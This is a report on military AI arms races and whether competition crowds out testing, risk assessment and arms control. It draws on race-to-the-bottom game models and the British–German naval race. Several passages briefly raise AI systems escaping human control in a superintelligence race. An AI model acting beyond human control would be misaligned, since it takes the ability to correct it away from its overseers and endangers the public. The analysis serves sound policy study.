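# Arms races and the displacement of stability planning in military AI

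## What an arms race is and what counts as stability planning

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rivals expand their forces or military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, officials, journalists and AI researchers have applied the phrase to the competition over military uses of artificial intelligence. Much of the older literature on arms races concerns whether they end in war. This report covers the narrower question of whether a race to field military AI can weaken the planning meant to prevent accidents and unwanted wars.

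An arms race may displace stability planning because armed forces have limited money, trained testers and time, and whatever they use to field a weapon is unavailable for checking it. Investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating around the world, according to Chatham House (2026), a London research institute. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy that ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, as The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported. An official who accepts that ranking has a reason to shorten a trial. It is harder to establish whether officials actually shorten trials, and whether they do so because of a foreign rival.

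Military AI has many uses, but four matter most here. Target-recognition software finds objects such as tanks or missile launchers in drone and satellite images. Decision-support software combines intelligence reports and proposes targets or courses of action to a commander. Drones are uncrewed aircraft, boats or vehicles, some of which can steer themselves or select targets with little human control. Early-warning software searches sensor data for signs of an attack, such as a missile launch.

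Many of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This makes them hard to check. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the extreme case of an early-warning system for nuclear attacks, which developers would have to train on simulated attacks because no large dataset of real ones exists.

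### When competition becomes an arms race

A definition of "arms race" has to exclude the routine replacement of old weapons. The political scientist Michael Wallace offered one in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) summarises. The rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the rivalry itself, rather than domestic politics, must drive the growth. Wallace put the historical norm at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. At 10 per cent a year, a budget doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about sixteen years at 4.5 per cent.

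Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) defines an arms race for use in a statistical test. Wallace fitted curves to each major power's arms spending, then multiplied the smoothed growth rates of the two parties to a dispute. The product is high only when both sides arm quickly. As an illustration, two states that each increase spending by 12 per cent would score 144, while a state at 20 per cent against a rival at 1 per cent would score only 20. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

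Critics challenged both the index behind those figures and the choice of disputes. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, repeated the test with other scholars' measures of an arms race and found that the link between arming and escalation did not depend on the measure or set of disputes. But the link may exist because states that expect to fight each other arm first. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, leans towards this explanation and points out that the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, did not come close to war.

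Other scholars set different thresholds or none. Colin Gray, a strategist whose 1971 definition many others borrowed, looked back on 25 years of such work and concluded that nobody could define the term usefully, according to an article on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks. That seems too pessimistic, because Wallace's criterion, though arbitrary at the edges, is explicit and can show that a competition is not an arms race. Both Scharre and Karaca (2026), in *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, reached that conclusion about military AI.

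Any definition of an arms race based on spending is hard to apply to AI. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology used in many products. Observers cannot count algorithms the way they could count battleships, and an accountant may struggle to say how much of a drone's price is for AI.

The threshold matters less, however, for the question of displaced safety work. Scharre's main worry is that the *perception* of a race will lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. An official who believes a rival is about to pull ahead can cancel a trial regardless of how fast the defence budget is growing.

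### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up in an arms race even when neither wants one. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to increase its own security decrease the security of others. Householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbors, but a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping also gains the means to cut off other states' shipping.

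Jervis found the reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better or worse off. The memorandum's author therefore favoured building but, as Jervis notes, never considered that neither side might build.

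Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that a build-up may be a state's best available policy if its surroundings are threatening enough, even if the build-up provokes a war. A race is dangerous when the build-up fits the state's situation badly and leaves it less secure. The same reasoning applies to safety work. A country that expects an invasion in the spring may be right to send half-tested drones to the front, but the same decision looks much worse when the threat is distant and deployment could wait a year.

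The right response to a rival depends largely on what it wants. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the usual prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that when a state is insecure, leaders also have to consider that their own measures may be making it more afraid. Telling the two apart takes patient study of the other side, and governments are bad at it partly because, as Jervis observes, they underestimate how much they threaten others.

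### Strategic stability and the second strike

The dilemma is most dangerous with nuclear weapons. Suppose states A and B each have fifty bombers spread over five airfields, and one bomb can destroy an airfield and everything on it. If A sends ten bombers without warning, two to each field, B may lose its entire force while A still has forty aircraft in reserve. B can make the same calculation about A. In a bad enough crisis, each side has a reason to strike first because the other does too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two perfectly rational players could fall into this trap, with each one's fear compounding the other's.

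If each state moves ten of its bombs onto submarines that the other cannot find, A can still wreck all five airfields, but B can then destroy ten of A's cities. A no longer gains anything worth having by striking first, and B can risk waiting when a radar operator reports something ambiguous. Both states now have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Their relationship has strategic stability, meaning that neither side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis.

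*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argues that deterrence takes more than having nuclear weapons. It disputes a journalist's claim that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack, even in strong shelters at ten separate sites. In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force has to meet six requirements. In war, it must survive the attack, make and pass on the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through air defences and destroy the target despite civil defence. In peacetime, it must operate year after year at a bearable cost while coping with false alarms and accidents. Wohlstetter therefore treated safety as a requirement for deterrence.

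The type of weapon also affects the pressure to race. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also attack the other side's missiles, so each new one worries the rival. Jervis argued that when both sides rely on submarine-launched missiles, neither side's missiles threaten the other's, so neither has to match the other's building programme and much of the pressure disappears. AI could bring some of it back by helping navies find submarines, although *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* casts doubt on this because the search would need many sensors and communicating under water is hard.

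Specialists have never agreed on a definition of strategic stability. The broadest definitions include peaceful relations in general. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, prefers a narrow one, in which a relationship is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its nuclear posture for fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This definition is useful because it puts crises and arms races on a single timescale. A frightened state may launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing missiles within months or build new ones over several years. Some of these precautions create new dangers. Sending mobile missiles out of their bases, for example, makes them harder to destroy but can also raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

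Gavin objects to the whole approach, arguing that there is little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or runaway escalation have been the main causes of modern wars, and that most historians now see even 1914 as the result of deliberate political choices. Acton had already conceded most of this point, accepting that politics brings states to the brink of war and claiming only that, once there, no state should feel forced to shoot first. This narrower claim is consistent with Gavin's history, but it makes the harm from neglecting stability hard to observe, because a weakness in crisis planning may do no visible damage until a crisis comes.

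### The work that makes up stability planning

"Stability planning" is a short name for defence work that lowers the chance of accident, misjudgement or unwanted escalation. Different offices do it, often with little contact between them, and it has five main parts:

- Testing shows whether a weapon works and how it fails. Operational testing does this with ordinary users in realistic conditions.
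- Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong with a weapon or a planned strike, how bad the result would be and which safeguards would help.
- Long-range analysis, including net assessment, compares rival military powers over years or decades, with their trends and weaknesses.
- Crisis communication gives rivals a way to explain a strange event before they react to it. Hotlines and advance notice of exercises are typical confidence-building measures, the general term for arrangements that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding.
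- Arms control limits the number, type or use of weapons by agreement, usually with some means of checking that the other side complies.

Arms control can be part of defence work even though it restrains a country's own forces. Schelling (2005) argues in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that measures against surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy, and that cooperating with potential enemies may improve a country's own military position. In the example of A and B, an agreement that let both sides keep their submarines hidden would make A safer than another fifty bombers would.

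### How to tell crowding out from an ordinary cut

Crowding out occurs when one activity shrinks because a competing activity takes the resources it needs, which here include staff, time and legal authority as well as money. A case must meet three conditions to count as crowding out by a race. First, a stability function must have shrunk, or officials must have bypassed it. Second, competition with a rival must have been a cause. Third, other plausible causes, such as cost-cutting or domestic politics, must have been considered fairly.

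The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, shows why the second condition is needed. Scharre recounts that the programme, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem called vortex ring state. In April 2000 vortex ring state brought down an Osprey and killed 19 service members. But the pressure the programme manager described was a funding deadline, with no mention of a rival's aircraft. Armed forces can evidently cut corners without an arms race, and anyone who ignored this would blame competition for ordinary bad management.

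Good evidence that a race caused officials to skip a check would be a record from the time in which they give a rival's progress as their reason. Timing is weaker evidence, because several things usually change at once. Speeches are weaker still, because anyone who already wanted to close an office for other reasons can use the race to justify it. There are also pressures to keep checks, since commanders want weapons that work and fear of a capable enemy can be a reason to test more thoroughly.

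A change in a testing office's budget proves little by itself about how closely the office scrutinises weapons. The budget may fall because a large programme has finished, because simulation has replaced some expensive trials, or because budgets are being cut generally. Scrutiny can also weaken while a budget rises. An office with $300 million to oversee 100 programmes has $3 million for each. If its budget rises to $330 million while a rush of new weapons brings the number of programmes to 200, it has only $1.65 million for each. An office can also keep all its money and staff but lose its function if commanders no longer have to wait for its results.

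Whether an arms race has displaced a function such as testing also depends on how developed that function was beforehand. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, assessed the Pentagon's methods for testing AI and found them, as quoted by Scharre, "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". A race cannot displace testing that nobody yet knows how to do, but it can delay the development of the methods.

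## How a race takes resources from safety and stability work

A race can take five resources away from stability planning: money, skilled staff, time before systems are fielded, the authority to say no, and leaders' attention. It may reduce some without reducing others, and outsiders can observe some far more easily than others. For example, a published budget shows how much money a testing office received, but hardly any public documents record how long a minister spent on a proposal for a hotline.

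### Five channels

When a defence ministry has to pay for more drones out of a fixed budget, test ranges and arms-control staffs are easy to cut because fewer contractors and voters support them than support a shipyard. Budget cuts are probably the least worrying way a race takes resources from safety and stability work, since a legislature can reverse them a year later.

Skilled staff take longer to replace than money. The people best able to work out how a target-recognition program will fail are often the people who could build the next one, and a ministry in a hurry wants them to build it. An engineer who moves from testing to development takes years of knowledge about how earlier systems failed, which more funding the next year cannot restore. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that a race between the United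 States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would divert time and resources from safety research.

Testing runs short of time because much of it comes last. If a minister has promised a drone by June and the developers finish three months late, the testers lose those three months. Suppose the drone has a fault that shows up on average once in every 1,000 flights. Testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it in 3,000 flights, a 63 per cent chance in 1,000, and a less than 10 per cent chance in 100. Haste also puts weapons into service when people understand them least. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) quote a warning by the analysts Geist and Lohn that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, a "break-in period" in which errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely.

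A minister can weaken a testing office's authority without cutting its budget, by granting a waiver, turning a binding approval into advice or letting someone more junior decide. Stafford and colleagues recount how President Eisenhower delegated decisions about nuclear weapons, allowing American commanders in Europe to use them if the Soviet Union invaded. This let the commanders respond even if they lost contact with Washington, but Eisenhower knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start an unintended nuclear war.

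Officials can also keep a veto but tolerate more risk before they use it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that something like this is happening with AI. The first risk analyses of nuclear systems, during the Cold War, set the risk thresholds by which societies still judge defence systems. AI has no agreed thresholds yet, and the paper accuses AI companies and some AI safety organisations of instead using risk tolerances distorted by talk of an arms race.

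Leaders' attention matters most for crisis communication and arms control. A treaty needs a head of government who cares about it, whereas a test engineer can do useful work for years without meeting a minister. During a race, briefings focus on the rival's latest weapon, and leaders want to know how many of their own will be ready and when. The loss of leaders' attention is the hardest effect of a race on safety and stability work to document, because records rarely show that an adviser failed to get a meeting.

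### Why safety work tends to lose

An official choosing between fielding a weapon sooner and making it safer can measure the benefit of speed by counting the drones delivered by the end of the year. The benefit of safety work usually comes later, perhaps in a crisis ten years away, after the official who funded it has moved to another job. It is also hard to see, because if better early-warning software prevents a false alarm, nothing happens, and nobody can prove that anything would have happened with worse software.

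Much safety work is also at a disadvantage because the rival shares the benefit. If state A makes its warning software less likely to mistake a satellite launch for an attack, state B is less likely to suffer a nuclear strike by mistake. B benefits without contributing, and A has no selfish reason to count B's gain when it sets its budget. Economists call this a public good and expect people to provide too little of it. A faster drone creates the opposite incentive, because A keeps the benefit and B bears part of the harm.

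This handicap affects some kinds of stability planning more than others. A uses operational testing to find out whether its own drone will work, so it keeps most of the benefit. Hotlines and arms control are worth little to A unless B gains too. A race will therefore probably take more resources from them than from testing, although an agreement that makes each side's restraint depend on the other's can avoid this problem.

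According to the "race to the bottom" argument, competition erodes safety because each side responds to the other's cuts. If A gains a month by cutting its testing, B cuts its own testing to win the month back. A then has no more of a lead than before, does less testing, and has the same reason to cut again. The two stop only when gaining another month is no longer worth the extra danger, and by then they may have cut much of their testing.

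### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express this argument as a mathematical model. The model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does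 not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This can happen because a laboratory may know its staff and budget exactly without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same safety level s. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Further cuts stop benefiting the team when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone.

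Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for a baseline race and for three races that each differ from it in one way.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
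| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ of 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer here, and so does a higher μ, which means that ability matters more relative to corner-cutting in deciding who wins. Extra teams make the race more dangerous, because each one has less chance of winning and so less reason to worry about what its own victory would cause, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

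Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When every team can see every other's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions. The last two rows of the table show that whether it is better for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other numbers. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need, so it would be rash to conclude from these results that governments should hide their progress.

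### Adding luck

In this first model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states have performance levels k1 and k2, each equal to capability minus safety, and state 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k1) / (exp(m·k1) + exp(m·k2)).

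The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever the states do. If state 1 leads by 0.1, it wins about 62 per cent of the time with m = 5, 73 per cent with m = 10 and over 99 per cent with m = 50. A high m suits a late stage of development, when engineers know what to do and the race is over who does it first.

Higher decisiveness generally raises the risk, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the main simulation, with high enmity, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that level. This considerably qualifies the earlier finding, and probably favours more openness in a young field such as battlefield AI,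 where nobody is sure which approach will work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also calculate how much less safety states choose when its benefits are shared. In the basic version of their model, only the winner's safety level matters. They then let the loser's count as well, since both sides may run dangerous tests before either wins. If a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, neither state knows its own capability, and the two safety levels count equally, each state chooses half as much safety as in the basic version, unless the stakes were so low that it had more safety than it needed. This is because each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now control only half of the danger.

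Their historical examples match the model less closely. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a build-up. But the model is about safety, and missile counts don't show whether the Americans tested or guarded their missiles less carefully.

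The atomic bomb is a closer match. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the race had become more decisive in the model's sense, and spending rose steeply. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The United States went ahead with the first test in 1945 after the team calculated that this was very unlikely. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the haste partly to fear of a German bomb, but they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose, which that fear cannot explain.

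### When catching up makes a race safer

The models so far describe a single decision. Stafford and colleagues instead model two states that learn over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. Knowledge has three levels, and at the third a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. A state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge permits, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is therefore less likely to cause a disaster. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both states receive −1 if there is a disaster.

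According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether the danger rises or falls as two rival states draw level depends on how hostile they are and how capable the lagging state is. If they are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off, and the risk rises if it catches up and joins in. If they are very hostile and the laggard is more capable, it gambles on the crude version it already has, because that gives it a real chance of winning. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Catching up reduces the danger in this case because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

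Stafford and colleagues compare the temptation to neglect safety in a technology race to the temptation to cheat near the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck will not risk disqualification, and those far behind have given up. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cutting across the grass.

The model implies that other countries could make a race between two bitter rivals safer by helping the laggard draw level, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. The paper warns against treating this as general advice, and it would be hard to follow anyway. In the model, each state sees exactly how much the other knows, but no government can measure a rival's military AI that precisely, and a government that misjudged the gap could increase the danger. Reducing enmity is safer, since in this model it never raises the risk.

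Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, the rivals hold back their most powerful version as long as each attempt to use it carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If research brings that chance below about 17 per cent, both states use that version at every stage and the total risk jumps. Further improvements then reduce the total risk. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so making it safer is more likely to help. In military AI, a modest improvement in, say, a drone's ability to tell soldiers from civilians could lead commanders to use it where they would previously have refused.

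### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers makes the basic trap easier to follow. Two states each have a budget of 1. They put shares a1 and a2 into speed and the rest into safety. State 1 wins with probability a1/(a1 + a2), and the prize is V. Less safety spending on either side means more accidents, and each state bears an expected loss of L(a1 + a2)/2. State 1's payoff is therefore

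V × a1/(a1 + a2) − L(a1 + a2)/2.

State 1 moves money into speed until a little more would raise its accident losses as much as its expected prize. That happens where V × a2/(a1 + a2)² = L/2. The two states are alike, so both choose the same share a, and the condition becomes V/(4a) = L/2. In equilibrium, a = V/(2L), up to a maximum of 1.

When the prize (V) and the loss from an accident (L) are both 10, each state spends half its budget on speed. Each has an even chance of winning the prize, so its expected gain is 5. Its expected accident loss is also 5, which leaves a payoff of 0. If both states cut speed to a tenth of their budgets, their chances of winning stay even, but the expected accident loss falls to 1 and each state's payoff rises to 4.

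However, neither state can be trusted to keep its share at 0.1. If state 2 stays at 0.1, state 1 does best by raising its own share to about 0.35, which lifts state 1's payoff to about 5.5 and leaves state 2 with 0.

If the prize doubles to V = 20, the equilibrium share reaches 1 and safety spending falls to zero. Each state expects to win 10 and lose 10 to accidents. Its payoff is still 0 because the added accident losses cancel the gain from the larger prize.

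### Changing the assumptions

Safety spending often improves performance, but the example assumes it does not. A trial that shows why a drone loses its target, for instance, also helps engineers to fix the problem. If each unit of safety money adds a fifth as much to a state's performance as a unit of speed money does, then with V = L = 10 the share going to speed falls from a half to a quarter. If safety money adds a third as much, the share falls to zero. No real ministry would spend its whole budget on safety, but the calculation shows how strongly the race to the bottom depends on assuming that safety money adds nothing to performance. The link between safety and performance is also a reason to expect states in a race to cut reliability testing less than checks that only prevent escalation.

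An accident may also harm only the careless side, as when a faulty aircraft kills its own crew. Each state's expected loss is then L times the share it puts into speed, and the equilibrium share is V/(4L), half the earlier figure. With V = L = 10, the states put a quarter into speed and each gets 2.5. Competition still leads them to take risks that both would prefer to avoid. Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model. They give the example of the US accepting heavy losses of its own during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil caused over 15,000 deaths as the military moved rapidly to more advanced aircraft. A peacetime government might have been less willing to accept such losses.

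Losing the race may be worse than an accident. If the loser suffers an additional loss D, each state behaves as if the prize were V + D. With V = L = D = 10, the states spend nothing on safety and each expects to end up with −10. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials may accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival.

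The published models mostly leave out the case where losing is worse than an accident. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, the range in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and Stafford and colleagues assume that the shared disaster is always worse than losing. That assumption is surely right for an accident that starts a nuclear war but probably wrong for a drone that hits the wrong vehicle, since most governments would accept many such accidents to avoid losing a major war. The models may therefore understate the pressure to cut corners on the safety of ordinary weapons. They may be more reliable for the rare systems, such as nuclear early warning, whose failure would be as bad as defeat.

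### Whether a state can afford its safeguards

Even if a race erodes safety, a government might argue that it has no choice. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines this argument as it applies to AI regulation generally. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety oversight now, win the race and fix any problems afterwards. This belief depends on three premises: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows development enough to matter, and that winning adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

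Abiri supports the first premise with two comparisons of American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity. Abiri attributes this to quickly falling costs, developers publishing many of their models, researchers changing jobs, and export controls that push Chinese firms to do more with fewer chips.

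On the second premise, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and notes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. On the third, Abiri expects deregulation to spread the means of disinformation and biological attack in the nearer term, and later to produce AI systems that nobody can control.

In the worked example's terms, Abiri thinks that V is smaller than politicians believe, that safety spending adds to performance, and that L is large. Each of these would lower the share that a sensible state puts into speed. The argument is strongest on V, but it applies only partly to weapons. A chatbot ranking measures software that anyone can try, and scores on an old test bunch together as the best models approach full marks. A military lead also depends on factories, trained crews and combat data, which spread more slowly. A six-month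 lead can be very valuable to a country that expects to fight within that time. The American strategy's preference for speed over perfection is much easier to defend if the United States expects to fight that soon than if it hopes for permanent dominance.

Abiri's argument leaves unanswered the harder objection that falling behind is itself destabilising. A state that sees its deterrent weakening may attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe this mechanism for superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, a rival that could not keep pace might strike the leader's data centres before the project was complete. They use this as an argument against racing, but it also counts against slowing down alone, because a country that did so while its rival carried on could become the one tempted to strike.

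In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed can shorten the most dangerous period. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the danger lies mainly in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has and each may miscalculate. In her view, a faster and more transparent race could end that period sooner. Brundage replies that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners, and that the consequences get worse as AI grows more capable.

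Brundage's argument seems stronger, because Kreps's depends on transparency as well as speed, and a race tends to reduce transparency. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy. If it does, the uncertainty that worries Kreps would last as long as the race. Kreps may still be right that a slow, secretive contest is worse than a quick one.

Others argue that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead and, if necessary, use part of it to get safety right. In the basic model, the leader does this, becoming more careful as the second team falls further behind. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on a government that wants to use its lead for safety and on China not attacking first. It also depends on the lead lasting, which Abiri's figures make doubtful.

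The objection about falling behind would be much weaker if both sides slowed down together. Whether they can depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race anyway, as state 1 does in the worked example. A RAND model of this kind suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until states have ways to coordinate. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, links the two views, finding that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

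In a trust dilemma, a reliable way to check on the other side may be enough. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Most military AI is harder to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

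A state can also take some steps without its rival's consent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster over winning or slowing the race, partly by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's. A country that can absorb a surprise has less to lose by being second, which in the worked example would reduce D and therefore the temptation to stop testing.

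## The British and German naval race, 1898–1916

At the end of the nineteenth century Britain had the largest navy in the world and Germany had a modest one. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, set out to narrow the gap with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. He wanted two large warships for every three British ones, as Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. Such a fleet would have a chance of winning a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would then accept Germany as an equal world power. According to a draft memo in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), his office chose battleships partly because Britain's lead in overseas bases and ships was too great for Germany to attack its weak point, merchant shipping.

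### Ships and budgets

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten heavy guns where earlier ones usually had four. It outclassed every other warship, including Britain's own. Germany adopted the new type at once, with a law in 1906 for three large ships a year and another in 1908 for four. According to *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (Brose, 2014), Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, had begun designing the Dreadnought and a faster type called the battlecruiser in late 1904. Britain was then at least as worried about France and Russia as about Germany. According to Bönker, Germany became a primary concern for British naval planners some time after 1906.

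The table shows yearly spending on both navies in millions of pounds. British ministers gave these figures to Parliament, and they appear in its official record, Hansard (1911), and in Hansard's *German Naval Expenditure*. The figures for 1911–12 are estimates.

| Year | Britain, new ships and armaments | Germany, new ships and armaments | Germany, whole navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–01 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
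| 1904–05 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 16.5 |
| 1911–12 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 22.0 |

Britain was cutting its spending on new ships until 1908–09, when Germany was spending almost as much. Britain then doubled its spending in three years. The increase was caused by a panic in early 1909, which Seligmann reconstructs in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now calculated that Germany would have 17, and possibly 21, to Britain's 18. Crowds and newspapers demanded eight new ships with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government had ordered two the year before, and it eventually agreed to eight.

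The Admiralty's evidence was partly right. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised contracts for two ships months ahead of schedule, though he said he had done it to get a better price. But neither ship entered service early. The director of naval intelligence thought Germany could finish its ships in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. British officers had toured the shipyards and the Krupp gun works and correctly reported that the facilities were excellent. They seem to have missed the slow deliveries of armour plate and the navy's cumbersome purchasing system.

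This was a failure of what would now be called net assessment. The Admiralty received only £500 a year for secret service work while it spent millions on new ships. Its two main sources during the scare were the naval attaché in Berlin and Dawson at Vickers, an arms firm that stood to profit from more orders. British intelligence had been thin for years, and there is little sign that the race had weakened it. Britain set up a secret service at the end of 1909, so the rivalry probably strengthened intelligence, though too late to affect the decision on the eight ships.

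When war broke out in 1914, Britain had built or was building 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany 26. Tirpitz had fallen short of his goal of two German ships for every three British ones, and Bönker judges that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started.

### Fisher and the missing naval staff

The Royal Navy had no equivalent of an army's general staff, which prepares war plans in peacetime, tests them in exercises and debates them. Fisher, who led the navy from 1904 to 1910, shared war plans with only a few officers he trusted and resisted creating a staff with its own authority. His critics in the navy forced an inquiry in 1909. McLay recounts that a committee of five ministers, chaired by the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, met fifteen times between April and July. The Admiralty set up a Navy War Council and promised to develop a staff, but in December its board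 postponed creating a corps of staff officers.

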